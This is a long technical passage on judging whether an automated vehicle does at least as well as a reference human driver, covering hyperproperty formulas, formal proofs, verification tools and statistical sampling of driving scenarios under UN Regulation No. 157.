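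In the standard cut-in, with the brakes of performance model 1, a driver who reacts after 1.0 second needs an initial gap of 9.1 metres to avoid a collision, and a driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds needs 11.9 metres. An automated vehicle that collides from a gap between these two values fails the strict standard but passes the lenient one. Waymo's NIEON applies the strict standard to its three possible manoeuvres.

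The formula above already expresses the strict standard. It covers every run of the reference driver, so a single collision-free one is enough to bind the vehicle. The lenient standard needs a different formula:

∀π ∃π′: (auto(π) ∧ F crash(π)) → (ref(π′) ∧ same(π, π′) ∧ F crash(π′))

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one". Whenever the automated vehicle collides, there must be a careful run through the same scenario that also ends in a collision. The word "some" goes with ∀ and "every" with ∃ because the careful responses appear in the condition of the rule, and moving a quantifier out of a condition reverses it.

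Under the strict standard, an inspector can prove a violation with two runs, one in which the vehicle collides and one in which a careful driver doesn't, and no further run can overturn that proof. Under the lenient standard, those two runs are not enough, because another careful driver might have collided. The inspector has to show that no careful response ends in a collision.

Clarkson and Schneider's theory makes this difference precise. They call a hyperproperty a *safety hyperproperty* if a finite number of finite runs is always enough to prove a breach, whatever runs one adds later. They prove that removing runs from a set can never break such a requirement. Removing runs can break the lenient standard, so it is not a safety hyperproperty. For example, a set of one vehicle run that collides and two careful runs, only one of which collides, is acceptable. Removing the careful run that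 collides makes the set unacceptable.

In practice, the lenient standard is often easier to check than this suggests. In the standard cut-in, braking earlier does no harm, so testing only the careful driver who is slowest to start braking is enough. This shortcut doesn't always work, though, because braking occasionally causes a collision, as in a few of the cut-ins that Ciuffo and colleagues simulated.

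### Random drivers

Neither formula works well when the drivers' behavior is random. If the automated vehicle collides in one run in a million of a certain scenario and the reference driver in one run in ten, the strict formula fails because the vehicle's rare collision can be paired with any of the reference driver's many collision-free runs. If instead the vehicle always collides and the reference driver does so once in a million runs, the lenient formula holds because each of the vehicle's collisions can be paired with the reference driver's rare one.

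Both formulas treat a run as possible or impossible and ignore how likely it is. Wang and colleagues developed a logic called HyperPSTL that can state the probability of a condition over one or more runs and compare such probabilities. In that style, dominance in collision probability is

P(F[0,T] crash(π)) ≤ P(F[0,T] crash(π′)) for every scenario s

where π is a random run of the automated vehicle through s and π′ a random run of the reference driver through s. It gives the sensible answer in both examples: the vehicle passes in the first and fails in the second. However, no single pair of runs can prove a breach any longer. An inspector has to estimate both probabilities from many runs and accept some risk of error.

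### How long the runs must last

The automated vehicle's collision is visible as soon as it happens. It is harder to confirm that the reference driver avoids a collision, because a driver who has not collided after ten seconds might still collide after eleven. If the formula has no time limit, no finite recording can confirm that the reference driver never collides. The strict standard is then not a safety hyperproperty, although it seems to need only two runs.

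A time limit T solves this, because a violation is then a pair of finite runs, one in which the vehicle collides before T and one in which the reference driver reaches T without a collision. Clarkson and Schneider call this type of requirement *2-safety* because two runs are always enough to prove a violation.

The choice of time limit T can change the verdict. In the standard cut-in with an initial gap of 35 metres, the driver from performance model 1 starts to brake after about 4.3 seconds and easily avoids the collision. A vehicle that never braked would collide after 6.3 seconds. With a limit of 4 seconds, neither the vehicle nor the reference driver has collided, so the vehicle passes. With a limit of 10 seconds, only the vehicle has collided, which is a violation. But a very long limit includes events unrelated to the cut-in. If T were ten minutes and the reference driver hit a deer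 in the ninth minute, that would excuse the vehicle's collision in the first few seconds.

The run can reasonably end when the conflict is over, for example when the reference driver is no longer faster than the car ahead. If the script contains no further events, it follows that the reference driver will never hit that car, so a longer recording is unnecessary.

A moment-by-moment comparison without a limit would require the vehicle to have had no collision as long as the reference driver has had none. A breach would be visible when the vehicle collides, but the rule would also penalise a vehicle for colliding *sooner* than the reference driver. In the standard cut-in with an initial gap of 12 metres, a vehicle that never brakes collides after 2.16 seconds and the driver from performance model 1 after 2.43 seconds. Both collide, so the scenario is unpreventable, yet the vehicle would still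 violate the rule.

Software can accidentally end the comparison before the reference driver collides. Finkbeiner points out that when HyperLTL is applied to finite runs, its time operators move through all the runs in step, so the comparison ends with the shortest one. If the simulator stops each run at impact, the vehicle's run ends at 2.16 seconds, before the reference driver's collision. Clarkson and Schneider model a run that ends by repeating its last state forever, which lets the comparison continue long enough to include that collision.

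### Comparing a car with itself

Engineers already use requirements on pairs of runs to look for hidden changes in emission controls. A manufacturer can program a car to clean its exhaust properly only when it detects the official test. One drive through that test can't reveal this, because the car cleans its exhaust properly throughout. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2020) describes a check that compares the official test with a slightly different drive. If a small change in speed leads to a large rise in emissions, the controls were probably tailored to the test.

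The starting definition, *robust cleanness*, covers every pair of drives and every moment. As long as the speeds in the two drives have stayed within a set tolerance of each other, the emissions must stay within a second tolerance. If the same drive can produce different emissions when repeated, the definition adds an existential quantifier (∃), which requires each possible result of one drive to have a close match among the possible results of the other.

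This definition turned out to be too easy to avoid, because a small delay can exclude the rest of a test. Suppose the speed tolerance is 2 km/h and the test driver starts to accelerate one second late, at 1 m/s². The speeds then differ by 3.6 km/h, which exceeds the tolerance, so the rest of the test doesn't count even if the exhaust is very dirty. Biewer and colleagues therefore allow small shifts in time as well as in speed. In their diesel tests, the new definition flagged a case that robust cleanness had missed. Scanlon and colleagues shifted the timing at junctions for a similar reason.

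Emissions testers can take the same car and drive the second run, which accident investigators cannot do. Their definition also includes tolerances, whereas under scenario-wise dominance a miss by one centimetre counts as a full success for the reference driver. One could add a tolerance by replacing gap(π′) > 0 with gap(π′) ≥ 0.5 metres in the condition on the reference driver. Under performance model 1, a collision in the standard cut-in would then count as a violation only if the initial gap was at least 12.6 metres, instead of 12.1.

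## What can be proved about the comparison, and what stands in the way?

Each pair of simulated runs shows whether the automated vehicle does at least as well as the reference driver in one scenario, but the initial gap alone can take infinitely many values. A proof can cover all these values at once, and in one simple case it is only a few lines long.

Suppose the automated vehicle and the reference driver start in the same lane at the same speed, with the same gap to the same lead car. Both can only brake, and the lead car follows a set path whatever happens behind it. At every moment, the automated vehicle's speed is no higher than the reference driver's. Let g be the initial gap, L(t) the distance the lead car has covered after t seconds, x(t) the distance the automated vehicle has covered, and y(t) the distance the reference driver has covered. The two gaps are then

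vehicle's gap = g + L(t) − x(t)

reference driver's gap = g + L(t) − y(t)

Because the vehicle is never faster than the reference driver, it never travels farther, so x(t) ≤ y(t) and its gap to the lead car is never smaller than the reference driver's. If the reference driver avoids a collision with the lead car, the reference driver's gap stays above zero, so the vehicle's does too and the vehicle also avoids the collision. This holds for any initial gap, starting speed and path of the lead car.

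Whether the two drivers in United Nations Regulation No. 157 meet the condition on speed depends on the scenario. In the standard cut-in with an initial gap of 12.5 metres, the driver from performance model 2 brakes first and slows to 40 km/h after 2.3 seconds, compared with 2.56 seconds for model 1's driver. Model 2's driver is never the faster in that time, so the proof applies to a vehicle that drives like model 2 and a reference driver from model 1. In a cut-out at 130 km/h, model 2's driver again brakes first, but model 1's driver brakes harder and becomes the slower after about 3.2 seconds. The proof then does not apply, and with the obstacle 141 metres ahead its conclusion is false, because only model 1's driver stops in time.

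The condition is sufficient but not necessary. After a cut-in, a reference driver from model 2 keeps slowing below 40 km/h to restore a long gap. A vehicle that settles at 40 km/h is then faster than the reference driver and breaks the condition, although it is in no danger.

The proof also doesn't cover how hard the automated vehicle hits the lead car in cases where the reference driver would hit it too. If the lead car is stationary, the automated vehicle, being slower, reaches it later, has only braked in the meantime, and so hits it no faster than the reference driver would. But a moving lead car might begin an emergency stop just after the reference driver would have hit it. The automated vehicle would then reach the lead car when it is moving more slowly, and could hit it harder.

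### Breaking the assumptions

More braking is not always safer, even for a driver who cannot steer, because being further back helps only if the danger stays in front. Suppose the reference driver's car and the automated vehicle are both travelling at 60 km/h, 28 metres from the line along which a pedestrian will cross, and he steps into their path after 2 seconds without looking. The reference driver doesn't brake, and the rear of the 4.3-metre car clears the line after 1.94 seconds. The automated vehicle brakes at 3 m/s², reaches the line after 2.06 seconds and hits him at 38 km/h. Braking at 6 m/s² would have stopped it 5 metres short of the line.

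A vehicle that brakes harder than the reference driver can be hit from behind. Suppose it is travelling at 60 km/h with an obstacle 50 metres ahead, and another car is following 15 metres behind at the same speed. The following driver starts to brake 1 second after the vehicle in front does, at 6 m/s². The reference driver brakes at 4 m/s² and stops after 35 metres, and the following car never comes closer than 9 metres. The automated vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 17 metres. This leaves far more room in front, as the proof guarantees, but the following car hits it at 34 km/h.

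The ordering disappears altogether when vehicles can steer, because a position on the road then has two coordinates. Suppose a crate lies 20 metres ahead and the next lane is empty. The reference driver swerves around the crate at 60 km/h. An automated vehicle that immediately brakes at 6 m/s² is slower throughout, but it needs 23 metres to stop, so it hits the crate at 22 km/h.

If the traffic reacts, L(t) is no longer the same in both runs. The proof concludes that the slower vehicle has the larger gap, and that gap can itself cause the difference, because a driver in the next lane may cut in only when the gap is large enough. The proof still holds as long as the lead car in the vehicle's run is never further back than the lead car in the reference driver's run. Anyone relying on the proof would have to show that the traffic model has this property.

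### Joining the two runs

For more complicated scenarios, the general method is to join the automated vehicle's run and the reference driver's run into one larger system, whose state contains the full state of each. Both runs start from the same scenario, use the same random draws and advance together. The comparison then becomes an ordinary requirement that the joint system never reach a state in which the vehicle has collided and the reference driver has finished the scenario without a collision.

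One run of the joint system contains both drivers' runs, so tools designed for requirements on single runs can check the comparison. When both copies are of the same program, the method is called *self-composition*. *Automata-Based Software Model Checking of Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a common technique for verifying hyperproperties. Here the copies have different drivers, but we can treat them as copies of a single program with a switch that selects the driver.

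A proof about the joint system usually needs an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. "No violation so far" is rarely enough, because it holds for a vehicle that is 1 centimetre behind the lead car and 50 km/h faster, but fails a moment later. In the braking case, the invariant is that the vehicle has travelled no farther than the reference driver and is moving no faster. In harder cases, much of the work is finding such a condition.

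In *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic*, Kolčák, Dubut and colleagues (2019) extended KeYmaera X, a program for building and checking proofs about moving systems, so that it could compare two cars. They wanted to prove, for example, that a car hits an obstacle more slowly if its emergency braking starts sooner. In their simplest example, two cars start from rest 1 metre from a wall, one accelerating at 1 m/s² and the other at 2 m/s². The first hits the wall at 1.41 m/s and the second at 2 m/s.

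The second car is faster at every moment, but this does not prove that it hits the wall harder. It reaches the wall after 1 second, when the first car is moving at 1 m/s and still has half a metre in which to speed up. Kolčák and colleagues therefore compare the cars at the same place instead of at the same time. In the joint system, they run one car's clock at a variable rate that keeps the two cars level.

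For two cars with constant accelerations a and b, initial speeds v₀ and w₀, and current speeds v and w, they used the invariant

a(w² − w₀²) = b(v² − v₀²)

A computer search found the equation, and Kolčák and colleagues write that they have no intuitive explanation for it. But it follows from the school formula v² = v₀² + 2ax, because both cars have covered the same distance x, so each side equals 2abx.

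Proofs of this kind can also reduce testing. Kolčák and colleagues point out that if increasing some setting always makes a system less safe, engineers need to test only the largest value. Suppose someone proves that an automated vehicle that avoids a collision in the standard cut-in at one initial gap also avoids it at every larger gap. The driver from performance model 1 needs a gap of 12.1 metres to avoid the collision, so one successful test at that gap would show that the vehicle does at least as well as the driver at all larger gaps at those speeds.

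### The cost of a second copy

Joining two systems doubles the number of variables, but it can square the number of states. Suppose we divide the standard cut-in into small steps:

- 600 values for the gap;
- 120 for the driver's speed;
- 40 for the driver's reaction timer;
- 120 for the other car's speed;
- 35 for its sideways position.

One driver's system then has about 12 billion states. The joint system needs only one copy of the other car, because that car doesn't react to either driver, but it still has about 35 quadrillion states. If the other car did react, the joint system would need two copies of it, one for each driver.

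Exhaustive search also requires a finite number of states, but real gaps and speeds vary continuously. Kolčák and colleagues note that proofs in a suitable logic don't have this limitation, because a formula with a few variables can describe infinitely many states. The braking proof at the start of this section lists no states, so having too many states for exhaustive search doesn't rule out proving the comparison.

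### When the rule alternates between "every" and "some"

The strict standard from the previous section covers every pair of runs, so checking it requires only the joint system. The lenient standard requires that for *every* run in which the vehicle collides, *some* careful run through the same scenario also collides. This change from "every" to "some" is called a quantifier alternation, and it makes checking require much more computation.

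To find a violation, a tool has to show that no careful run collides, so it must track all the careful runs at once. If the reference driver's system has 20 states, those runs could occupy any of about a million sets of states, and with 40 states the number rises to about a trillion.

In the worst case, each further alternation can add another exponential to the computing time. A regulator would add an alternation by requiring, for example, that some careful driver collides *however the other road users respond*. Computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general, so faster computers won't remove it. But a regulator can avoid it by choosing the strict standard or a reference driver with only one response to each scenario.

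For software whose variables can take infinitely many values, the difference is even greater. Finkbeiner and colleagues developed a method that can find violations of rules with one such alternation. It is necessarily incomplete, so finding no violation doesn't prove there is none.

### Questions that no algorithm can answer in general

A car is a *hybrid system*, meaning that its speed and position change continuously while its software makes discrete decisions, such as when to start braking. Whether a hybrid system can reach a given state, such as a collision, is *undecidable* in general, which means no algorithm gives the right answer for every such system.

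No algorithm can decide every question about whether a hybrid system reaches a given state, because hybrid systems can imitate computer programs. A continuous variable can store a whole number n as 1/2ⁿ, so halving the variable adds one to the number and doubling it subtracts one. Two such variables and rules for switching between them are enough to imitate any program. An algorithm that could decide every question about reaching a state could therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, which is known to be impossible. The joint system of two drivers is a hybrid system, so this applies to the comparison too.

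The result rules out a universal method, but not a proof for a particular vehicle. The imitation also needs unlimited time and perfect precision, which a cut-in does not provide. Suppose each run lasts 10 seconds and both drivers choose their braking every 0.1 seconds, using only arithmetic and comparisons. Each driver then makes 100 decisions, and an algorithm for this kind of question about real numbers can in principle determine whether any initial speeds and gap lead to a violation. The algorithm can be impractically slow with many variables. Kolčák and colleagues note that KeYmaera X relies on such an algorithm and would no longer be guaranteed to produce an answer if it allowed exponentials and logarithms, which appear in some formulas for drag.

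### Perception without a specification

The comparison so far assumes that the automated vehicle receives exact distances and speeds. A real vehicle gets them from cameras, radar or lidar, usually through neural networks. A proof that included a camera network would need a requirement such as "whenever the image shows a pedestrian, the network reports a pedestrian". But nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the images that show a pedestrian, which is why engineers train a network on examples.

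A tool can still check narrower requirements, for example that the network's answer to one photograph stays the same if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. The result does not cover a photograph of another street. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and the limited range of properties that engineers can express among the current challenges in verifying neural networks.

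One way around the problem is to assume that the sensors report every car ahead within 0.2 seconds and its distance to within half a metre. The proof then covers everything that happens after the sensors, and testers measure how often the assumption holds. But the assumption is most likely to fail in unusual scenes, such as a pedestrian carrying a large mirror, and the proof does not apply when it fails. Faster tools could handle more states, but they would not remove this obstacle. That would require a usable definition of what the sensors ought to report.

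### What current tools can check

Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, tested several tools for requirements on more than one run, using a laptop and a limit of 200 seconds per problem. Most of the problems concerned security or software, and none involved driving. These four results give an idea of the sizes:

| Problem | States in each copy | Time |
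|---|---|---|
| Find a robot's path on a 10 × 10 grid that avoids every possible adversary | 100 and 36 | 3.4 s |
| Compare runs of the bakery algorithm, which makes programs take turns | 996 and 996 | 0.9 s |
| Check a simplified model of a queue shared by several programs | 4,914 and 548 | 3.6 s |
| Check whether a conference system leaks confidential reviews | 16,036 and 16,036 | No answer in 200 s |

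The conference system had only three reviewers and two articles. Macedo and Pacheco then merged the two copies, removed duplicate cases and described the states more compactly. The reduced system had 160 states, and the tool gave an answer in 115 seconds. Simplifying the model can therefore help far more than using a faster computer. But when the cut-in is divided into small steps, it has about 750,000 times as many states per driver as the conference system had before these reductions.

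Some tools avoid listing the states by turning the whole problem into one large logical formula. They can find a violation quickly but may be unable to prove that there are none. With such a tool, Macedo and Pacheco found a known bug in a more realistic model of the shared queue in 19 seconds. For the corrected queue, the search took 5.5 hours and was inconclusive because it covered only the first few steps of each run.

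Tools for verifying neural networks face different limits. The benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) range from a network with 275 parameters to one with 68 million. At least three benchmark sets concern control. One contains the 275-parameter network, which has six inputs. Another contains networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, and a third has about 203,000 parameters and four inputs. The 68-million-parameter network generates images, but only five inputs vary in the problem set for it. The tools did not necessarily solve all of these problems.

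A network that only decides how hard to brake when another car cuts in could be as small as these control networks. It needs about five inputs: the two cars' speeds, the gap between them, and the other car's sideways position and sideways speed. A network that starts from camera images has thousands or millions of inputs. One benchmark in the competition has 1.2 million.

Checking the network alone is not enough, because each braking decision changes the speed and gap on which the next one depends. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) present the latest round of a competition for tools that check the network and the machine it controls together in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Many of these tools calculate the set of states the machine could reach after one step, then two, and so on. They have to overestimate each set to avoid missing a reachable state, so the sets can grow until they include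 collisions that could never happen.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved that an automated car in a single lane never collides with the car ahead or behind, however long the trip lasts. The automated car has to check its surroundings at least once in a set period, and its braking power may vary within limits. The proof holds for any values of that period and those limits, and it gives a condition for checking whether a control action is safe. Software can use the condition to override a neural network while the car is driving, or to limit the network to safe actions.

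Engineers can also check a network before anyone uses it, by searching for any state in the model where the network's action breaks the condition. Prebet and colleagues did this for two networks that had learned to drive in a simulator, and found many unsafe actions.

Their proof concerns a single car and has no reference driver, but the same technique could be applied to the braking proof at the start of this section. It would search for any joint state in which the network lets the vehicle become faster than the reference driver before its next decision. If no such state existed, the vehicle would satisfy the condition on speed in every scenario the model covers.

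### A proof covers only the model

Prebet and colleagues checked networks trained in a simulator that didn't match the written description of the driving task, and they attribute some of the unsafe behaviour to this mismatch. A network that behaves well in the simulator can still be unsafe in the model used for the proof, and one that is safe in the model can be unsafe on the road.

Sogokon and colleagues stress that the surroundings of an automated vehicle are hard to model. They describe a proposal to state the assumptions about the surroundings in a contract, so that the guarantee holds only while the assumptions do. For the braking proof, the contract would state that the lead car ignores the cars behind it, nothing crosses the road, and no following car is too close.

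Researchers on an unmanned aircraft project wanted to prove that the control software followed the British rules of the air. The rules run to about 15,000 words, and the researchers formalised three short passages, including the duty to turn right when two aircraft approach head-on.

The reference driver is also part of the model. Even if a vehicle is correctly proved to do at least as well as the driver in performance model 1, it could still crash in cut-ins where the driver in performance model 2 would not.

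## What does a sample of scenarios show?

When nobody can prove that an automated vehicle does at least as well as the reference driver in every scenario, a manufacturer can still run both through a sample of scenarios and count the violations. The value of that count depends on how the manufacturer describes and chooses the scenarios and how many it runs.

### Describing a scenario with a few numbers

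Engineers turn a type of scenario into a *parameter space* by choosing a few numbers to vary. For the standard cut-in, these are the speeds of the two cars, the initial gap between them and the sideways speed of the car cutting in. Each point in this four-dimensional space is one scenario. UNECE, the UN commission that publishes Regulation No. 157, lists other possible parameters in the annex, including the width and slope of the lanes, the friction of the road, the light, the weather and the size of the other vehicles.

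Describing a scenario with a few numbers leaves out much of what the other car does. In the standard cut-in, that car keeps a constant forward speed and moves sideways at a constant rate, which real drivers rarely do. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* tested how much such simplifications matter. It used drone recordings of cars and trucks at six places on German motorways, and selected 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases in which the vehicle ahead braked harder than 2 m/s². None of the recordings contained a collision or a near-collision, so the study simulated each case with ten initial distances, from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds behind the other vehicle.

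Four driver models first went through the recorded movements, with these numbers of collisions:

| Driver model | Cut-ins (3,620 runs) | Cut-outs (8,190 runs) | Braking ahead (4,820 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver from the Regulation's main text | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Performance model 1 | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 266 | 21 | 6 |
| Performance model 2 | 387 | 23 | 15 |

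The first two drivers collide so often behind a braking vehicle because, as implemented in the study, they ignore its deceleration and wait for the time to collision to fall. In the study's cut-ins, performance model 2 did slightly worse than the driver from the main text, but it did far better on the grid of cut-ins that Alms and colleagues simulated. The two studies used separate implementations of the drivers and covered different speeds, but the choice of scenarios probably explains part of the reversal.

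The study then ran the same drivers through several simplified versions of each case and checked whether they failed in the same cases as before. A failure was a collision, a time to collision below 1 second, or coming too close to the limit of what braking could achieve. For cut-ins, a version with constant speeds, like the Regulation's, generally reproduced the failures less well than one that added the other car's average acceleration. Making the lane change instantaneous was usually much worse, because the driver had less time to react and failed in cases that were harmless with the recorded movements.

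For a braking vehicle ahead, the Regulation's parameters are its speed before, its speed after and its average deceleration. Scenarios simplified to these parameters missed many failures. This can happen when the vehicle ahead brakes harder at first. Suppose it slows from 60 km/h by braking at 6 m/s² for two seconds and then at 2 m/s² for another two. Its average deceleration is 4 m/s², but after four seconds it has travelled 8 metres less than if it had braked at 4 m/s² throughout, so the driver behind has that much less room.

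In cut-in and braking scenarios, the best results generally came from a statistical method that summarises the whole movement in four or five numbers. No version was best for every driver, scenario type and kind of failure. The study recommends that future amendments to the Regulation require manufacturers to justify their choice of parameters. This justification is even more necessary when comparing two drivers, because simplification can change either driver's outcome. Simplification hides a violation if it removes the automated vehicle's collision or adds one for the reference driver.

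### Points on a grid

The simplest way to choose scenarios is to use a grid of parameter values. The data sheets in Regulation No. 157 show simulated cut-ins for own speeds of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h, combined with the other parameters. Anyone can repeat such a grid and see which regions it covers, but its size grows quickly with each added parameter. Ten values for each car's speed, 60 for the gap and 30 for the sideways speed make 180,000 scenarios. Four more parameters with ten values each make 1.8 billion.

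A reference driver with random behaviour requires more simulation runs, because each scenario has to be repeated. De Gelder and Op den Camp used a grid of 50,000 points to map where a skilled and attentive driver avoids a collision with a braking car ahead. Their driver follows a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, brakes at up to 6 m/s² and has a random reaction time that averages 0.92 seconds. They repeated each scenario until they were 99% sure whether the driver collides in more or less than half of the runs, or until they reached 100 runs. This takes at least seven runs per point, or 350,000 for the grid. If the car ahead loses 85% of its speed at 5 m/s², for example, the driver usually avoids the collision at 20 m/s but not at 30 m/s.

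A grid can miss violations that lie between its points. Suppose an automated vehicle needs an initial gap of 12.4 metres to avoid a collision in the standard cut-in, and the reference driver from performance model 1 needs 12.1. Every gap between those values is a violation. A grid with a point at every whole metre misses them all, because the vehicle and the reference driver both collide at 12 metres and neither does at 13.

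As with the cut-ins that Alms and colleagues simulated, the share of grid points that end in a collision isn't a collision rate. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) nevertheless proposes measuring the volume of the dangerous part of the parameter space, which doesn't require data on how often scenarios occur. It argues that for highly automated vehicles, comparing volumes gives about the same result as comparing crash rates.

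That can't be true of every pair of vehicles. Suppose one vehicle crashes in 30 equal cells of the grid that each occur once in a million cut-ins, and another crashes in 10 cells that each occur once in 10,000. The second vehicle crashes in a third of the volume but about 33 times as often. Volume also depends on the scale. Gaps from 1 to 10 metres take up a tenth as much space as gaps from 10 to 100 metres, but the two ranges are equally large if the engineer uses the logarithm of the gap.

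### Drawing scenarios from traffic data

An engineer can give each scenario its proper weight by drawing scenarios at random from a distribution that matches real traffic. De Gelder and Op den Camp had 63 hours of data from 20 experienced drivers on a fixed route with urban roads, rural roads and motorways. They found 1,300 cases of a car braking ahead, 297 cut-ins and 291 approaches to a slower car. They estimated the distribution with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve around each observed scenario and adds the curves up. To draw a new scenario, a computer picks an observed one at random and shifts its numbers slightly.

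They used the same distribution to define "reasonably foreseeable", the other half of the Regulation's ban on foreseeable and preventable collisions. A regulator chooses how often, per hour of driving, a scenario may fall outside the foreseeable range. The range then has to satisfy

scenarios per hour × probability of falling outside the range = chosen limit

Cut-ins occurred 4.71 times per hour. If no more than one cut-in every 10 hours may fall outside the foreseeable range, the range must contain 97.9% of them. One such range covers gaps of at least 3.1 metres, with the other car travelling at 70% or more of the following car's speed. If the limit is one every 100 hours, the minimum gap falls to 0.9 metres and the minimum speed to 10%. In the standard cut-in, the other car travels at 67% of the following car's speed, so the scenario is unforeseeable under the first limit but foreseeable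 under the second.

The result also depends on the statistical method. De Gelder and Op den Camp also fitted a curve to only the most extreme tenth of the observations. With a limit of one in 100 hours, this put the hardest foreseeable braking by a car ahead at 3.4 m/s², compared with 5.4 m/s² for the first method. They warn that the first method may be imprecise beyond the most extreme observations. They also estimate that the hours of data needed roughly match the hours in the limit, so a limit suited to a large fleet, such as one in a million hours, would need about a million hours of data.

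### Drawing dangerous scenarios more often

*Monte Carlo sampling* draws n scenarios from the traffic distribution f and estimates a driver's collision rate as the share that end in a collision. In 10,000 draws of each scenario type, de Gelder and Op den Camp's driver collided 9 times behind a braking car, 24 times in cut-ins and never when approaching a slower car. Nearly all the computing time went into scenarios without a collision.

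*Importance sampling* draws from a different distribution g that contains more dangerous scenarios, then corrects for this with weights. To estimate the violation rate, let V(x) be 1 if scenario x is a violation and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

violation rate ≈ (1/n) × sum of V(xⱼ) × f(xⱼ)/g(xⱼ), with each xⱼ drawn from g

If g makes a scenario 50 times as likely as it is in traffic, each violation in that scenario counts as one fiftieth of a violation. The estimate is then right on average, as long as g can produce every scenario in which a violation could occur.

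Suppose close cut-ins make up 1% of all cut-ins, and an engineer makes them half of a sample of 10,000. Each close cut-in then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the sample contains 40 violations, all in close cut-ins, the estimated rate is 40 × 0.02/10,000, or 0.8 in 10,000. Plain sampling would need about 500,000 draws to be as precise. But a single violation in the other half of the sample would add 1.98 in 10,000 to the estimate, more than twice what the 40 violations in close cut-ins add. Importance sampling works badly if the violations turn up where the engineer didn't expect them.

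De Gelder and Op den Camp built g around the plain draws with the lowest times to collision and obtained these collision rates:

| Scenario type | Collisions per million scenarios | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 781 | 55 |
| Cut-in | 2,060 | 65 |
| Approach to a slower car | 2.6 | 2.1 |

For cut-ins, 10,000 plain draws gave a standard error of 489 per million. Reducing that to 65 per million would take about 480,000 draws. The estimate in the last row is still very uncertain, since its standard error is 80% of the estimate itself.

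The crash rates are unrealistically high, despite their small standard errors. With 4.71 cut-ins and 20.6 cases of braking ahead per hour, this "skilled and attentive" driver would crash about once every 39 hours. One possible reason is that the cut-ins have no sideways speed, so the driver gets no warning from the other car's drift. De Gelder and Op den Camp's later study of parameters found that instantaneous lane changes cause too many failures. The smoothing may also produce combinations of speed and gap that drivers rarely allow. The researchers present the case study as a proof of concept and say that a real assessment would need evidence of the simulation's fidelity.

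### Sampling whole stretches of traffic

Testing a vehicle on a sample of cut-ins can't show whether it provokes them by lingering in other drivers' blind spots. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes two tests for use by an independent examiner. The first resembles a driving test, with fixed scenarios of varying risk that the vehicle passes or fails. The second puts the vehicle into simulated traffic, where conflicts arise on their own, and estimates its crash rate.

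An earlier paper on the same framework, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), gives the probability of a stretch of traffic as

P(starting state) × P(first actions | state) × P(second actions | state) × …

where the actions are those of the surrounding drivers. Importance sampling can then change the probability of a single action. Suppose a driver would cut in closely at some moment with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the simulator raises it to 1 in 10. A run in which the driver does so gets a weight of 0.01, and a run in which he doesn't gets 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. If the simulator interferes several times in one run, the weights multiply.

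*TeraSim* (2025), which describes a simulator built on this approach, argues that fixed sets of scenarios can't give a reliable crash rate because they don't follow the frequencies of natural traffic. But simulating natural traffic directly is impractically slow. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in one time step between one in a billion and one in a million. Estimating the crash rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 crashes, which means simulating between 100 million and 100 billion steps.

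The simulator has to estimate how dangerous an action is before the automated vehicle responds to it. In the 2025 version of the framework, it multiplies how often the action occurs by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash, using a model of human driving in place of the automated vehicle. This works well for finding situations that people find hard. But violations are situations that the reference driver handles and the automated vehicle doesn't, so the human model may not rate them as dangerous, and the simulator may not make them more common. The resulting estimate is still unbiased, but it may depend on a few violations with large weights. Liu and colleagues themselves cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

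The automated vehicle's crash rate also has to be compared with the reference driver's. Running the reference driver through the same simulated traffic would test whether the automated vehicle does better overall, but the two drivers soon meet different situations, which makes it hard to identify individual cases where the automated vehicle does worse.

### A sample without violations

Suppose n = 10,000 independent draws from the traffic distribution contain no violation. If the true violation rate is v, the probability of this is (1 − v)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when v is about 3/n. With 95% confidence, the violation rate is therefore at most about 3 in 10,000.

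At 4.71 cut-ins per hour, 3 violations per 10,000 cut-ins is about one violation every 700 hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day could have 14 violations a day. To lower the bound to 3 in a million, the manufacturer needs a million runs without a violation.

The calculation assumes a new random sample of scenarios. If engineers find five violations, correct the software and rerun the same 10,000 scenarios, a clean result shows only that they fixed those five. The rule also doesn't apply to a grid of scenarios, because its points aren't drawn at random.

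Finding one violation disproves scenario-wise dominance, but when scenarios vary continuously, no number of runs without a violation can prove it. If a group of violations makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 random draws will include none of them. Searching for violations may find them sooner, but it doesn't show how common they are.

### Why both drivers should get the same sample

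In the earlier example with 10,000 scenarios, the automated vehicle had 65 collisions and the reference driver 95. Only the reference driver collided in 35 scenarios, and only the vehicle in 5. The difference is 30 collisions per 10,000. Let b = 35, c = 5 and n = 10,000. Because both drivers went through the same scenarios, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 6.3 per 10,000

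If each driver had gone through a separate sample of 10,000, with collision rates of p = 0.0065 and q = 0.0095, the standard error would be

√((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n) = 12.6 per 10,000

Pairing halves the standard error. The 95% confidence interval for the vehicle's advantage runs from 18 to 42 collisions per 10,000 with paired runs, and from 5 to 55 with separate samples. Separate samples would need about 40,000 scenarios each to match the precision of the paired runs.

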